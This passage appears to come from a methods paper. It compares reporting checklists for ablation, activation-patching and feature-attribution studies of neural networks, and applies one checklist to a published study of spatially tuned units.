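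Lan and colleagues' advice agrees with much of the list above. They recommend testing on held-out kinds of data, reporting negative cases and running the method on null baselines, such as untrained networks. An untrained network is a useful baseline for a fitted decoder, but less so for lesions of a classifier's own performance, because an untrained classifier is already at chance. They recommend ablation as a remedy for studies that only observe correlations, but their main tables don't cover how to choose a replacement value or when to refit. They also warn that passing a checklist can give a false sense of rigour. This applies to the list above too, since researchers can report every item and still have chosen the wrong control.

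The best-known advice on related experiments concerns activation patching, which copies a unit's activity from a run on one input into a run on another. Counterfactual ablation is one use of it. According to *A Mechanistic Lens on Semantic Conflicts* (2026), Zhang and Nanda showed that results can vary substantially with the metric and the patching method. Heimersheim and Nanda advise reading a result as evidence of a causal contribution under a specified setup, not as a full explanation of what the model does. Both points support reporting the replacement value and the metric. Patching leaves the model's weights fixed, so the questions of whether to refit and what penalty to use don't arise.

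*From Approximation to Emergence* counts evidence for a circuit as strong when patching restores the behaviour, ablation destroys it, a simpler replacement for the circuit preserves it, and the effect carries over to held-out examples. It also recommends patching unrelated activity as a control, which serves the same purpose as ablating random units.

The guidance most similar in form to the list above is the ten-item list that Sarpong and Commey (2026) propose in *Local Additive Feature Attribution* for studies that score input features, such as pixels or words. Like the list above, theirs includes the unit of analysis, the reference values, the meaning of a feature's absence, the number of samples, random seeds and uncertainty. They include reference values and the meaning of absence because a Shapley value is undefined until the analyst says what happens to absent features. They also ask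 researchers to name the known failures that might apply to their setting, which would suit lesion studies too.

The checklist excludes research on a network's internal parts. It has no item for refitting after a removal or for choosing units on separate data. It does include the mathematical axioms a method satisfies, but these matter for lesions mainly when a study reports Shapley values.

Kousar and Zia's eight-step protocol is the most detailed on controls and statistics. It covers the reference data, paired tests, size-matched changes, equivalence margins, several metrics, joint lesions and positive controls. They had less need for a rule about choosing units because they ablated every block, and they kept all weights fixed. A study that measures unique contribution, or searches thousands of units for a few important ones, also needs the items on refitting, penalties and selection.

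### The list applied to a published study

Luo and colleagues' study of spatial units is a useful test case because it combines ranked units, joint removal and refitted decoders. The table below compares their published methods with the list.

| Item | Stated? | Detail |
|---|---|---|
| Unit and location | Stated | Individual units within one layer at a time |
| Activity or weights | Stated | Neither; they left units out of the decoder's input and kept the network intact |
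| Replacement value | Stated | None needed, because the decoder no longer had an input for the unit |
| Refitting | Stated | New linear decoders on the remaining units, by the same procedure as before |
| Penalty | Stated | L2 (ridge) |
| Penalty strength, scaling and tuning rule | Not stated | |
| Normalisation layers | Not stated | Matters little here, because the lesion didn't affect the network |
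| Single or joint removal, and order | Stated | Growing shares of the units, highest score first |
| How they chose units | Stated | Scores for spatial tuning or, separately, the size of decoder coefficients |
| Data for the tuning scores | Not stated | The activity maps cover the whole room, so they probably include test locations |
| Type of control | Stated | Equally many random units |
| Number of random draws, and matching on activity or variance | Not stated | |
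| Metric and baselines | Stated | Error relative to the size of the area, with two strategies that ignore the image |
| Uncertainty over inputs | Stated | 95 per cent intervals from a bootstrap over locations |
| Uncertainty over separately trained networks | Not stated | |
| Code | Stated | Public |

The study covers most of the minimum set and clearly states the most important item, that it trained new decoders after each removal. Bootstrapping over locations is also a good choice because the 24 views from one location are not independent.

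The unreported penalty strength matters most for the test that ranked units by their coefficients, because readers can't tell how much of the rise in error came from the penalty and how much from lost information. If test locations contributed to the tuning scores, the bias probably works against the study's conclusion, since it would tend to select units that are especially informative about those locations.

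The controls are a bigger weakness. Highly tuned units may differ from random ones in activity and variance. Without matched sets or a stated number of random draws, error curves that look similar are only rough evidence that tuning makes no difference to the effect of ablation. An equivalence test would have checked whether the curves differed by less than a margin chosen in advance.
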